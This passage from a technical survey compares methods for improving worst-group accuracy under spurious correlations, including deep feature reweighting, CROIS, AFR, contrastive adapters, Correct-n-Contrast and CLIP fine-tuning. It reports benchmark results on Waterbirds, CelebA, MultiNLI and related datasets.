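The filter had only a small effect on accuracy. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.5% to 77.3%, a statistically significant difference over five runs, and average accuracy stayed at 83.0%. On FEVER, average accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.4%, but worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 50.5% to 50.2%. FEVER had the higher rate of labelling errors among its outliers, so if these errors were the main limit on JTT, its worst group should have improved more. However, both datasets have fairly clean labels outside the outliers, and Chen and colleagues used upweighting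 factors of at most 4. Wrong labels could do much more damage in a noisier dataset with the factors of 50 or 100 used on the image benchmarks.

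## How much of the model must be retrained?

Group DRO, IRM and JTT all train every weight in the network, and JTT does so twice. On the standard benchmarks, most of that training seems unnecessary. An ordinary ERM model usually already has features that distinguish the birds or the hair colours, and refitting only its last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group gives about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO. The balance matters because training only a small part of the model on unbalanced data can give much lower worst-group accuracy than no training at all.

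### What each option trains, and what access it needs

| Option | What training changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | every weight | the weights, and enough computing power to train them |
| Last-layer retraining | the final linear layer of a model already fine-tuned on the task | the weights for the fine-tuning, then only embeddings |
| Linear probe | a new linear classifier on a frozen pretrained model | embeddings of the inputs |
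| Adapter | a small network that transforms the embeddings of a frozen pretrained model | embeddings of the inputs and of the class names |

Last-layer retraining and a linear probe both fit a linear classifier to fixed embeddings, but a linear probe takes the embeddings from a model that hasn't been trained on the task. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers, so a two-class last layer has 4,098 parameters to fit, compared with more than 20 million in the whole network.

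The adapters that Zhang and Ré tested have two layers. The first reduces an image embedding $u$ to a shorter vector, and the second restores it to its original length:

$$f(u) = W_2^\top \, \sigma(W_1^\top u)$$

Here $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. The zero-shot rule then compares $f(u)$, instead of $u$, with the text embeddings of the class names. Some companies give customers a model's embeddings but not its weights, so those customers can only use a linear probe or an adapter.

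### Are the right features already there?

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on each of several versions of Waterbirds. They tested each model on ordinary images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary images (%) | Worst group, grey background (%) |
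|---|---|---|
| background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the model that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background classified birds on a grey background almost as well as a model trained only on images of that kind. It had features for the bird, but the background features outweighed them when the two conflicted. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the model's score for a full image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two contributions add up in the last layer, a new last layer can keep the bird's contribution and reduce the background's.

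Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, extended this comparison to models trained with specialised robustness methods. They refitted each model's last layer and found that the features learned by ERM were highly competitive with those learned by the specialised methods.

### Deep feature reweighting

The method that Kirichenko and colleagues built on this finding is deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has five steps:

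1. Fine-tune the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training set.
2. Compute the embeddings of the validation examples, and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Keep every validation example from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to this balanced set $\hat{D}$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the resulting weights.

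For two classes, step 4 is a logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \sum_{i \in \hat{D}} \ell(w^\top u_i + b,\, y_i) + \lambda \|w\|_1$$

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the classifier ignores those features. On Waterbirds the balanced set has only about 500 images for 2,048 features, and leaving out the penalty lowers worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7%. The penalty strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it by fitting on half of the validation data and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half.

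The balanced sets are small on the other benchmarks too. The smallest MultiNLI group has 613 validation examples, so a balanced set of all six groups uses 3,678 of the 82,462 available. CelebA's validation set has the same proportions as its training set, so it should contain about 170 blond men, which gives a balanced set of about 680 faces.

These numbers leave out the labelling needed to find the rare examples. At CelebA's proportions, finding 170 blond men, the smallest group, means checking nearly 20,000 faces. If the class labels are already known, only the 3,000 or so blond faces need checking.

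### Why the last layer needs fresh data

The next table gives worst-group accuracy for ERM and three versions of DFR. For the last column, Kirichenko and colleagues left the minority groups out of the first training run and used them only to refit the last layer.

| Benchmark | ERM (%) | Refitted on validation data (%) | Refitted on reused training data (%) | Features trained without minority groups (%) |
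|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 71.5 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 58.0 | 66.5 |

Standard DFR, which uses validation data, scores within 1.5 points of the original group DRO results on three benchmarks and 3.0 points below them on MultiNLI. It lowers average accuracy by 0.7 points on MultiNLI and by 4 to 5 points on the other three benchmarks.

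Reusing the training data to refit the last layer works less well, especially on CivilComments. A network that has memorised the few training images of waterbirds on land embeds them differently from new ones, so a last layer fitted to the memorised images doesn't suit the new ones. This would also explain the odd result on CelebA, where features trained without any blond men did better than features trained with them. In the first case, the network had not seen the blond men before the last layer was refitted.

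Nguyen and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion. Their method, classifier retraining on independent splits (CROIS), trains the network with ERM on one part of the data, then uses group DRO to retrain only the last layer on another part that has group labels. They tested how much each choice mattered by measuring worst-group accuracy, using 30% of the training data for the second stage.

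| Benchmark | Last layer, new data (%) | Whole network, new data (%) | Last layer, reused data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.2 | 79.8 | 75.2 |
| CelebA | 90.4 | 78.3 | 69.2 |
| MultiNLI | 78.0 | 75.1 | 67.9 |
| CivilComments | 69.1 | 69.1 | 67.6 |

This fits the earlier explanation that group DRO fails on large networks because they can reduce the loss to almost zero in every group. A last layer alone has far less capacity to memorise, and the loss on the new data is still substantial, so group DRO has a loss to reduce. Group DRO is also easier to tune when only the last layer is trained. On CelebA, group DRO on the whole network failed completely with a very strong $\ell_2$ penalty, while CROIS gave consistent results across penalties.

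CROIS needs few group labels if the rare group isn't too rare. With group labels on 10% of CelebA's training data, plus the validation labels used to choose the model, it reached 90.3% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 88.3% for group DRO with all the labels. On Waterbirds, labelling 10% gave only 83.5%, and Nguyen and colleagues couldn't test 5% because their sample contained no examples of a minority group. When they used only validation labels, half for retraining and half for choosing the model, CROIS scored 90.9% on Waterbirds, 88.5% on CelebA, 77.4% on MultiNLI and 70.3% on CivilComments. These scores roughly match DFR's, though CROIS leads by almost 3 points on MultiNLI.

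Retraining more of the network on the small balanced set doesn't help. Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the last two layers worked about as well as refitting only the last one, and that refitting the last block of layers lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.3 on CelebA. Retraining all the layers gave 35.6% on Waterbirds, but that network started from random weights and had only a few hundred training images. An ImageNet model fine-tuned in full on the balanced set is a fairer comparison, and it scored 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, almost 4 points below DFR on each.

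### Refitting without group labels

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) replaces the balanced set with weights based on the model's own predictions, much as JTT replaces group labels with errors. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network with ERM on 80% of the training data until it converges. They then run it on the remaining 20%, record the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that it gives to the correct class of each example, and compute the weights

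$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i} \exp(-\gamma \, \hat{p}_i)$$

where $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of examples in the class, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly poor predictions count. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with a probability of 0.05 has about 52 times the weight of one with 0.95 in the same class. Finally, they refit the last layer with these weights and a penalty that keeps it close to the original.

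AFR doesn't have to stop training the first model early, as JTT does, because it looks for errors on held-out data, where even a fully trained model does badly on the minority groups. On Waterbirds with $\gamma = 4.4$, landbirds on land get 23% of the total weight, landbirds on water 15%, and the two groups of waterbirds 31% each. But the held-out fifth of the training set contains only about 11 photographs of waterbirds on land, so these few images get nearly a third of the weight. Refitting the whole network with these weights would risk memorising those images.

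AFR's worst-group accuracy is 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. AFR beats JTT on all but CivilComments, where it is 0.6 points lower. In Qiu and colleagues' timings, AFR took 6% longer than ERM on average and JTT took 205% longer.

AFR still uses group-labelled validation data to choose $\gamma$, the penalty and the stopping point. Qiu and colleagues report that AFR achieved nearly all of its gain on Waterbirds with five labelled examples, whereas DFR with the same five did worse than ERM. Five images are hardly enough to distinguish good settings from slightly worse ones, so many settings probably work on Waterbirds. With $\gamma$ fixed at 4, no penalty and 100 training steps, AFR scored 84.4% on Waterbirds and 72.1% on CelebA, well above ERM on both.

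That tolerance doesn't provide a default $\gamma$ for a new dataset. Qiu and colleagues searched $\gamma$ values from 1 to 3 on CelebA, from 4 to 20 on Waterbirds, and from 100 to 100,000 on MultiNLI. Someone with no group labels would have little basis for choosing among these ranges.

CelebA also shows a limit of weighting by errors. The ERM model does badly on blond women as well as blond men, and there are about 16 times as many blond women. Weights large enough to help the men therefore give the women far too much influence, and accuracy falls on people who aren't blond. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the most balanced weights it could from the predictions and class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups either. With weights based on the true groups, the same last layer reached about 86% on the worst group. The 4-point gap seems to come from missing information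 about gender, which a better formula wouldn't supply.

In detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays from two sources, AFR raised worst-group accuracy from the ERM model's 4.4% to 56.0%, but average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 70.1%. DFR reached 59.8% worst-group and 64.2% average accuracy. These are poor results for a two-class task, and the benchmark may not be a very useful test of robustness to spurious correlations. By the paper's counts, about 9% of the training images from each source show pneumonia, so the ERM model probably failed more because the disease is rare than because of where the images came from.

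*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that last-layer retraining can work with even fewer labels, using only a handful of class labels and no group labels except to choose the model.

### When cheap training does harm

Linear probes and adapters take even less compute to train, because they don't require fine-tuning the network. Zhang and Ré trained both with ERM on frozen embeddings from CLIP with a ResNet-50. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the change from zero-shot classification in brackets. The second column compares the sizes of two training groups in the same class.

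| Benchmark | Largest and smallest group | Zero-shot (%) | Linear probe (%) | Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 and 56 | 36.6 | 7.9 (−28.7) | 60.8 (+24.2) |
| CelebA | 22,880 and 1,387 | 74.0 | 11.9 (−62.1) | 36.1 (−37.9) |
| Living-17 | 1,076 and 1,009 | 6.0 | 53.3 (+47.3) | 70.7 (+64.7) |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 4,039 and 431 | 39.1 | 51.3 (+12.2) | 68.8 (+29.7) |

Average accuracy rose in all eight cases, even where worst-group accuracy fell most. On CelebA, the linear probe misclassified 88% of the worst group but raised average accuracy from 81.9% to 94.7%, so someone who checked only the average would think the probe was a clear improvement.

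The balance of the training groups explains much of this. In CelebA's training set, 98% of the men aren't blond, so using gender to predict hair colour lowers the loss in ERM training, which zero-shot CLIP doesn't undergo. The groups in Living-17 are almost equal in size, so ignoring one of them would raise the average loss considerably. There, training on the labels corrects the varieties that CLIP misplaces.

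Balance can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10.02 is unbalanced 9 to 1 and both methods help there. The groups within a class differ only in their source, so there is no obvious reason why fitting the larger group would cause errors on the smaller one, and it may even reduce them. Waterbirds is harder to explain, because the adapter helps and the linear probe hurts on the same data. Unlike the linear probe, the adapter is non-linear and keeps the text embeddings as its reference points, and either difference could matter.

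Contrastive adapters do much better on CelebA with the same CLIP embeddings, so missing information in the embeddings doesn't explain the damage. DFR's results suggest that balanced data would also help a linear probe. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted one to frozen ImageNet features using a group-balanced set, its worst-group accuracy was 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA.

### What a new last layer can't restore

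The last layer receives only the embedding, so if a network gives a waterbird and a landbird the same embedding, every last layer puts them in the same class, however well balanced the data. A linear last layer also can't use information that only a non-linear rule can extract from the embedding.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a case of this with two-part images. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed the class, a car or a truck. When the digit matched the class in every training image, refitting the last layer recovered little. Worst-group accuracy was comparable to the 61.4% they got by refitting a network trained on digits alone, and guessing would give 50%. When the digit matched in 99% of the images, the refitted layer came close to the best achievable accuracy, so exceptions in just 1% of the images were enough for the network to learn features for the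 vehicles. With items of clothing or other digits in the bottom half, refitting worked well even without exceptions.

Pretraining can supply features that a network can't learn from a small dataset. Without ImageNet pretraining, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, which has too few images for a network to learn good features for birds, but 85.0% on the much larger CelebA.

Retraining only the last layer can also fall short when the features are only partly suitable. ImageNet models tend to classify by texture, whereas people use shape. On images where shape and texture conflict, the standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on a version of ImageNet with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the same images raised it to 81.4%.

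Last-layer retraining also needs some rare examples, which were scarce in Delzer and Bender's datasets. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested the extreme case, a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples in the training or validation data. They left out DFR and AFR, saying earlier work had established that both fail under these conditions. Without minority examples, DFR can't build a balanced set and AFR has no exceptions to upweight, even if the embedding contains everything needed. This is consistent with the findings of Kirichenko and colleagues, who withheld the minority groups from the first training run but had them available for the refit.

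Zaazou and Thomas instead retrained the image encoder before training a classifier for the task. They pasted each cut-out object onto many random backgrounds, averaged the embeddings so that the backgrounds mostly cancelled out, and trained the encoder to produce that average whatever the background. An ordinary linear probe on the new encoder then scored above 90% on the worst group. The method needs no group labels, but the user has to know that backgrounds are the problem and have some cut-out objects. In their tests, 50 cut-outs were nearly enough for the best results. The test conditions favoured the method because the birds and backgrounds used for retraining came from the same two collections as Waterbirds. However, a control model trained on the same composite images with ordinary class labels scored lower, so the extra data can't explain the whole gain.

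Unlike refitting the last layer, retraining the encoder can also destroy useful features. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced the averaged embeddings with one arbitrary target for each class, the encoder still reached 90.2% on the worst group of artificial images like those it had trained on. But its worst-group accuracy fell as low as 11.7% on real photographs from a different source.

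## How does contrastive fine-tuning help?

On CelebA, an ordinary adapter lowered CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 36.1%. When Zhang and Ré added a contrastive loss to the adapter's training, the accuracy rose to 90.0%. A contrastive loss compares examples and moves some of their embeddings closer together and others further apart. It works well when a spurious attribute divides a class, if training compares the right examples. On benchmarks without such an attribute, the ordinary adapter usually does better.

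### Anchors, positives and negatives

Contrastive learning compares one example, called the anchor, with other examples. Training pulls the anchor's embedding towards the embeddings of some of them, called positives, and pushes it away from the embeddings of others, called negatives. In CLIP's pretraining, for instance, the anchor can be an image, with its own caption as the positive and the other captions in the batch as negatives. With labelled data, positives usually come from the anchor's class and negatives from other classes.

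If zero-shot CLIP recognises waterbirds on water but not on land, the embeddings of waterbirds on land must lie closer to the embedding of "landbird" than to that of "waterbird". Pulling the two groups of waterbirds together should therefore help. Zhang and Ré found that CLIP models and adapters with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to embed the groups of a class closer together. On CelebA, ordinary adapter training could fail to bring the groups closer.

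Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, give a theoretical reason for this link. They define the alignment loss of a class, $L_{\text{align}}$, as the average distance between the embeddings of two of its groups, taking the pair of groups that are furthest apart. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the worst-group loss in the class exceeds its average loss by at most

$$B\,C_1\,L_{\text{align}} + \max_g \; C_2 \sqrt{\frac{8 \log(k/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

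$B$ limits the size of the last layer's weights, $C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change with the class scores, $C_2$ is the largest possible loss, $k$ is the number of groups in the class, and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. If two embeddings are close, a last layer with limited weights must give them similar scores, so their losses can't differ much.

The bound is too loose to guarantee much on the benchmarks. For the 56 waterbirds on land, with $\delta = 0.05$, the second term alone is about $0.73\,C_2$. Even if the two groups had identical embeddings, the bound would allow a gap of almost three quarters of the largest possible loss.

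Distance between groups isn't necessarily a problem either, because two groups can be far apart and both still be closer to the right class name than to any other.

### Training a contrastive adapter

Zhang and Ré's method needs only CLIP's embeddings and the class labels of the training examples to train the adapter:

1. Compute the embeddings of the training images and classify them zero-shot.
2. Take each misclassified example as an anchor. Draw its positives at random from the examples of the same class that CLIP classified correctly.
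3. Find the examples from other classes whose embeddings are most similar to the anchor's, and draw the negatives from these.
4. Update the adapter with the contrastive loss on these examples.
5. Update it again with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which compares images with class names. For this step, repeat the misclassified examples until each class has as many of them as correctly classified ones.

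Steps 4 and 5 alternate throughout training. Let $z$ be the adapter's output for the anchor, scaled to length 1, and let $z_p$ and $z_m$ be the outputs for a positive and a negative. With $P$ positives, a set $\mathcal{M}$ of negatives and a temperature $\tau$, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \log \frac{\exp(z^\top z_p/\tau)}{\exp(z^\top z_p/\tau) + \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \exp(z^\top z_m/\tau)}$$

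Each fraction approaches 1, and its logarithm approaches 0, when the anchor is much more similar to the positive than to any negative.

Suppose an anchor has similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 to two positives, and 0.4 and 0.2 to two negatives. With Zhang and Ré's temperature of 0.1, the exponentials are 148.4 and 20.1 for the positives and 54.6 and 7.4 for the negatives. The two fractions are $148.4/210.4 \approx 0.705$ and $20.1/82.1 \approx 0.245$. The loss is the average of their negative logarithms, 0.35 and 1.41, which is 0.88. If training raises both positive similarities to 0.7 and lowers the negative ones to 0.3 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.02.

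The negative with a similarity of 0.4 contributes 7.4 times as much to the denominator as the one with 0.2. Negatives that are far away contribute very little, so the method selects nearby ones.

The ordinary adapter's loss has the same form, but its only positive is the name of the correct class and its only negatives are the names of the other classes. On a two-class task, each image therefore has one positive and one negative. The contrastive adapter uses up to 2,048 of each, though Zhang and Ré found that one positive and one negative per anchor gave a large improvement over zero-shot classification.

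On Waterbirds and CelebA, Zhang and Ré replaced the zero-shot predictions with clusters of embeddings, one cluster per class, because this gave better worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The anchors are therefore images whose cluster doesn't match their class, rather than images that zero-shot CLIP gets wrong. On Waterbirds, they also drew the negatives from the 4,096 nearest images of the other class, but neither class has that many training images. The search for nearby negatives therefore had no effect there, and the gain must come from the rest of the method.

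On Waterbirds, the two losses worked much better together than separately. With embeddings from CLIP's ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 56.3% with the cross-entropy loss and repeated misclassified examples, 60.7% with the contrastive loss alone, and 83.7% with both. The ordinary adapter scored 60.8%, so repeating the misclassified examples didn't help by itself. Results with the contrastive loss alone also varied widely between runs, probably because that loss arranges the images relative to one another without tying them to the class names.

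### Gains and defeats

The next table gives worst-group accuracy for two of CLIP's image encoders.

| Benchmark and encoder | Zero-shot (%) | Ordinary adapter (%) | Contrastive adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 36.6 | 60.8 | 83.7 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 25.7 | 78.4 | 86.9 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 74.0 | 36.1 | 90.0 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 62.1 | 36.7 | 84.6 |
| Living-17, ResNet-50 | 6.0 | 70.7 | 62.0 |
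| Living-17, ViT-L/14 | 4.0 | 82.7 | 80.0 |
| CIFAR-10.02, ResNet-50 | 39.1 | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10.02, ViT-L/14 | 72.0 | 87.0 | 82.2 |

On Waterbirds with the ResNet-50, the gain over zero-shot CLIP is 47 points, or 34 points using the paper's other zero-shot figure of 49.8%. Results were similar with five other image encoders, two of them from CLOOB, a model similar to CLIP. Across all seven encoders, the contrastive adapter scored between 80.7% and 86.9% on Waterbirds, while zero-shot accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 47.0%.

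The contrastive loss made a much larger difference on Waterbirds than on CelebA. Zhang and Ré also fitted a linear probe after balancing the examples that matched their cluster against those that didn't, a version of deep feature reweighting with guessed groups. With the ResNet-50, this probe reached 89.6% on CelebA and the contrastive adapter reached 90.0%, a difference within the spread between runs. On Waterbirds, the best version of the probe reached only 63.9%.

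The contrastive adapter does less well on average accuracy. On Waterbirds with the ResNet-50, it scored 89.4%, below zero-shot CLIP's 92.2% and the ordinary adapter's 96.0%. On CelebA, it scored 90.7%, well above zero-shot CLIP's 81.9% but below the ordinary adapter's 94.2%.

The contrastive adapter had higher worst-group accuracy than zero-shot classification on all nine of Zhang and Ré's benchmarks. The zero-shot baseline was weak on CivilComments, where they used GPT-Neo embeddings. The adapter raised worst-group accuracy there from 16.0% to 50.1%, but average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 54.2%, little better than guessing on a two-class task.

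The ordinary adapter did better than the contrastive adapter on five of the nine benchmarks, by 2 to 9 points. Zhang and Ré suggest that the ordinary adapter works better when the training groups are balanced. That fits Living-17, but the ordinary adapter also did better on CIFAR-10.02, where the groups are unbalanced. The type of group fits the results more closely. The contrastive adapter was clearly ahead on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, the three benchmarks with a spurious attribute. In the five where it did worse, the groups are varieties of a class, images from different sources, or satellite images from different regions.

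A nearest-neighbour test supports this explanation. Zhang and Ré gave each test image the class of the training image with the most similar embedding. This rule reached 64.0% worst-group accuracy on Living-17, slightly above the contrastive adapter, but only 19.4% on CelebA. A gibbon's nearest neighbour is apparently often another ape, so there is little need to move gibbons towards gorillas. In CelebA, a blond man's nearest neighbour is probably often a man who isn't blond, which the adapter corrects by bringing blond men and blond women together.

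### Training on 100 images

Because an adapter has few weights, it might need fewer examples than a full network. Zhang and Ré tested this on random subsets of Waterbirds that kept the original group proportions. With 100 training images, including a single image from the smallest group, the contrastive adapter's worst-group accuracy was 20.8 points above zero-shot CLIP's. It was also 42.6 points above that of a ResNet-50 trained with Spread Spurious Attribute, the method that predicts groups from a small labelled set. With 250 images the lead was 25.9 points. (The paper also puts Spread Spurious Attribute 17.6 points below zero-shot CLIP, which would make the lead on 100 images 38.4 points, so one of these figures is probably wrong.)

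This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss. The adapter started from CLIP's embeddings and the other network from ImageNet weights, and CLIP may have better features for this task. The gain over zero-shot CLIP is more informative because both methods use the same embeddings.

Training the adapter also takes little compute. With the ResNet-50 embeddings, the adapter has 263,424 weights, about 1% as many as a standard ResNet-50. Training it for 100 epochs on Waterbirds took about 30 minutes on one GPU.

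### Other contrastive designs

Contrastive losses can also train larger parts of a model. Correct-n-Contrast retrains a whole network. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes fine-tuning CLIP with its pretraining loss. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) adds terms to this loss for a spurious attribute that the user describes in words.

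| Method | What training changes | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive adapter | a small network on frozen embeddings | class labels |
| Correct-n-Contrast | every weight, after training another network to guess the groups | class labels |
| Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss | both of CLIP's encoders | class labels, written as captions |
| Fine-tuning with a described attribute | the last layer of each CLIP encoder | class labels and the attribute's name, or an attribute label on each image |

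### Correct-n-Contrast and the choice of pairs

Correct-n-Contrast first trains an ERM model, as JTT does, with regularisation to keep it from memorising the training labels. The model's predictions serve as a guess at the spurious attribute, though clustering its embeddings worked better than using the predictions directly. A second network then trains on a weighted sum of a contrastive loss and the cross-entropy loss. For each anchor, the positives are examples of the same class for which the first model made a different prediction, and the negatives are examples of a different class for which it made the same prediction.

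For example, the anchor might be a waterbird on land that the first model misclassified as a landbird. Its positives are waterbirds that the model classified correctly, mostly on water. Its negatives are landbirds that the model also classified as landbirds, mostly on land. The anchor shares its background with the negatives and its type of bird with the positives, so the network can achieve a low loss only by relying on the type of bird.

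Zhang and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by relaxing the rules for choosing pairs. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positives and negatives by class only | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| Any example of another class as a negative | 82.2 | 79.2 |
| Any example with the same prediction as a negative | 86.1 | 75.0 |
| Full method | 88.5 | 88.8 |
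| ERM, for comparison | 62.6 | 47.7 |

Choosing pairs by class alone gave no improvement over ERM on Waterbirds. Bird and background usually match in the training data, so the network can separate most positives from most negatives by the background. It can therefore learn a spurious correlation with a contrastive loss, just as it can with an ordinary loss.

In the same experiment, alignment loss only roughly predicted worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the version that scored 82.2% had a lower alignment loss than the one that scored 86.1% (6.22 against 6.67). An estimate of how much information the embeddings contain about the background ranked these two versions correctly.

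The full Correct-n-Contrast method came within 1.4 points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and was level with it on CelebA, without using group labels in training. It beat the researchers' own runs of JTT by 4.7 points on Waterbirds and 7.3 points on CelebA. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was about the same as JTT's (68.9% vs. 69.3%), but its average accuracy was much lower (81.7% vs. 91.1%).

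Correct-n-Contrast also loses less accuracy than JTT when the guesses are poor. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on a version of Colored MNIST with five classes and five colours, first with the true colours and then with some replaced at random. With a quarter of the colours replaced, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.2% for Correct-n-Contrast and from 78.4% to 43.6% for JTT. Both drops are large, but the first models' guesses on the real benchmarks were fairly accurate, matching the true attribute for 94.7% of images on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA.

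### Fine-tuning CLIP with its own loss

Goyal and colleagues turn each class label into a caption, such as "a photo of a [class name]". They then continue training both of CLIP's encoders with its original contrastive loss, and use the updated encoders to classify new images by the zero-shot rule. They do not try to identify groups, and they choose the method's settings by ordinary validation accuracy.

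The main tests use images from new sources rather than groups defined by a spurious attribute. The table gives results for a CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The shifted test sets contain sketches, artistic renditions and other unusual images of ImageNet classes. The last column shows the effect of averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Shifted test sets (%) | Shifted test sets, averaged weights (%) |
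|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 61.3 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 81.8 | 60.5 | 61.8 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 82.6 | 60.2 | 63.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improves accuracy on ImageNet but lowers it below the zero-shot level on the shifted sets. Contrastive fine-tuning improves accuracy on both. Fitting a linear probe before fine-tuning protects accuracy on the shifted sets equally well, so the contrastive loss is clearly better there only after weight averaging.

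One of the tests measures accuracy on the worst group. On satellite images taken later than the training images, accuracy in the worst region was 41.3% with the contrastive loss, 39.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 18.7% for zero-shot CLIP.

Goyal and colleagues couldn't attribute the improvement to any one feature of the method. On wildlife-camera photographs, freezing the text encoder lowered accuracy on new cameras by 1.3 points, and updating both encoders with a cross-entropy loss lowered it by 0.6 points. Using one caption template instead of 80 made no difference on ImageNet. When a batch has several images of the same class, the contrastive loss treats the captions of the other images as negatives, even though they name the correct class. Removing these false negatives lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a two-class medical dataset.

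### Describing the spurious attribute

Yang and colleagues tested CLIP's own loss, with and without their additions, on Waterbirds. (A different Yang and colleagues wrote the benchmark study that supplied some of the group DRO results.) They trained only the last layer of each encoder, which projects its output into the shared space. In preliminary experiments, this gave better worst-group accuracy than training the full encoders.

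Their method first helps the user find the spurious attribute. An object detector lists the objects in the training images, and the software ranks each object by how much CLIP's accuracy on a class drops when the object is absent. For ImageNet's class "baby pacifier", the top-ranked object was a baby. CLIP recognised only 30.8% of the pacifiers in validation images without a baby. Someone then has to judge whether the object is spurious or part of what defines the class, which takes much less work than labelling every image.

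Training adds terms to CLIP's loss, some to separate the classes and others for the attribute. One version applies the attribute terms to text and requires only a description of the attribute. The other applies them to images and requires an attribute label for every image.

| Method | ResNet-50, average (%) | ResNet-50, worst group (%) | ViT-L/14, average (%) | ViT-L/14, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
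| Zero-shot | 90.8 | 44.9 | 88.5 | 34.0 |
| ERM | 93.5 | 54.4 | 96.8 | 58.1 |
| Group DRO | 83.3 | 73.7 | 94.1 | 90.8 |
| CLIP's loss | 81.3 | 77.1 | 97.2 | 89.7 |
| With a described attribute | 84.7 | 77.5 | 97.1 | 89.7 |
| With attribute labels on images | 83.2 | 77.5 | 96.9 | 90.5 |

Almost all the gain in worst-group accuracy comes from CLIP's own loss, and the attribute terms add at most 0.8 points. The paper's abstract reports gains of 23 and 32 points over ERM at the same average accuracy, but with the ResNet-50, average accuracy fell by about 9 points or more.

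The success of CLIP's own loss is surprising, because choosing pairs by class alone gave Correct-n-Contrast nothing on Waterbirds. The false negatives may be part of the reason. Suppose a batch contains $n_y$ images of the anchor's class and $n_o$ of the other class, and every image of a class has the same caption. If $s_y$ and $s_o$ are the anchor's similarities to the right and wrong captions, divided by the temperature, the part of the loss that matches images to captions is

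$$-\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{n_y e^{s_y} + n_o e^{s_o}} = \log n_y + \log\Big(1 + \frac{n_o}{n_y}\, e^{s_o - s_y}\Big)$$

The contrastive loss has a factor of $n_o/n_y$ where cross-entropy has a factor of 1. At Waterbirds' proportions, $n_o/n_y$ is about 3.3 for waterbirds and 0.3 for landbirds, so the contrastive loss penalises mistakes on the rarer class more heavily. That could help the ViT-L/14, whose worst group was waterbirds on land. It can't explain the ResNet-50's gain, because its worst group was landbirds on water.

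The attribute terms had more effect on which part of the image the ResNet-50 used. Yang and colleagues compared heat maps of the model's evidence for the correct class with boxes drawn around the birds, using their own score from 0 to 1. On the worst group, the ResNet-50 scored 0.13 after fine-tuning with CLIP's loss, 0.50 with a described attribute and 0.59 with attribute labels. The ViT-L/14's score barely changed. Heat maps show only imperfectly what a model relies on, but the ResNet-50 results suggest that a model can have good worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without focusing on the bird.

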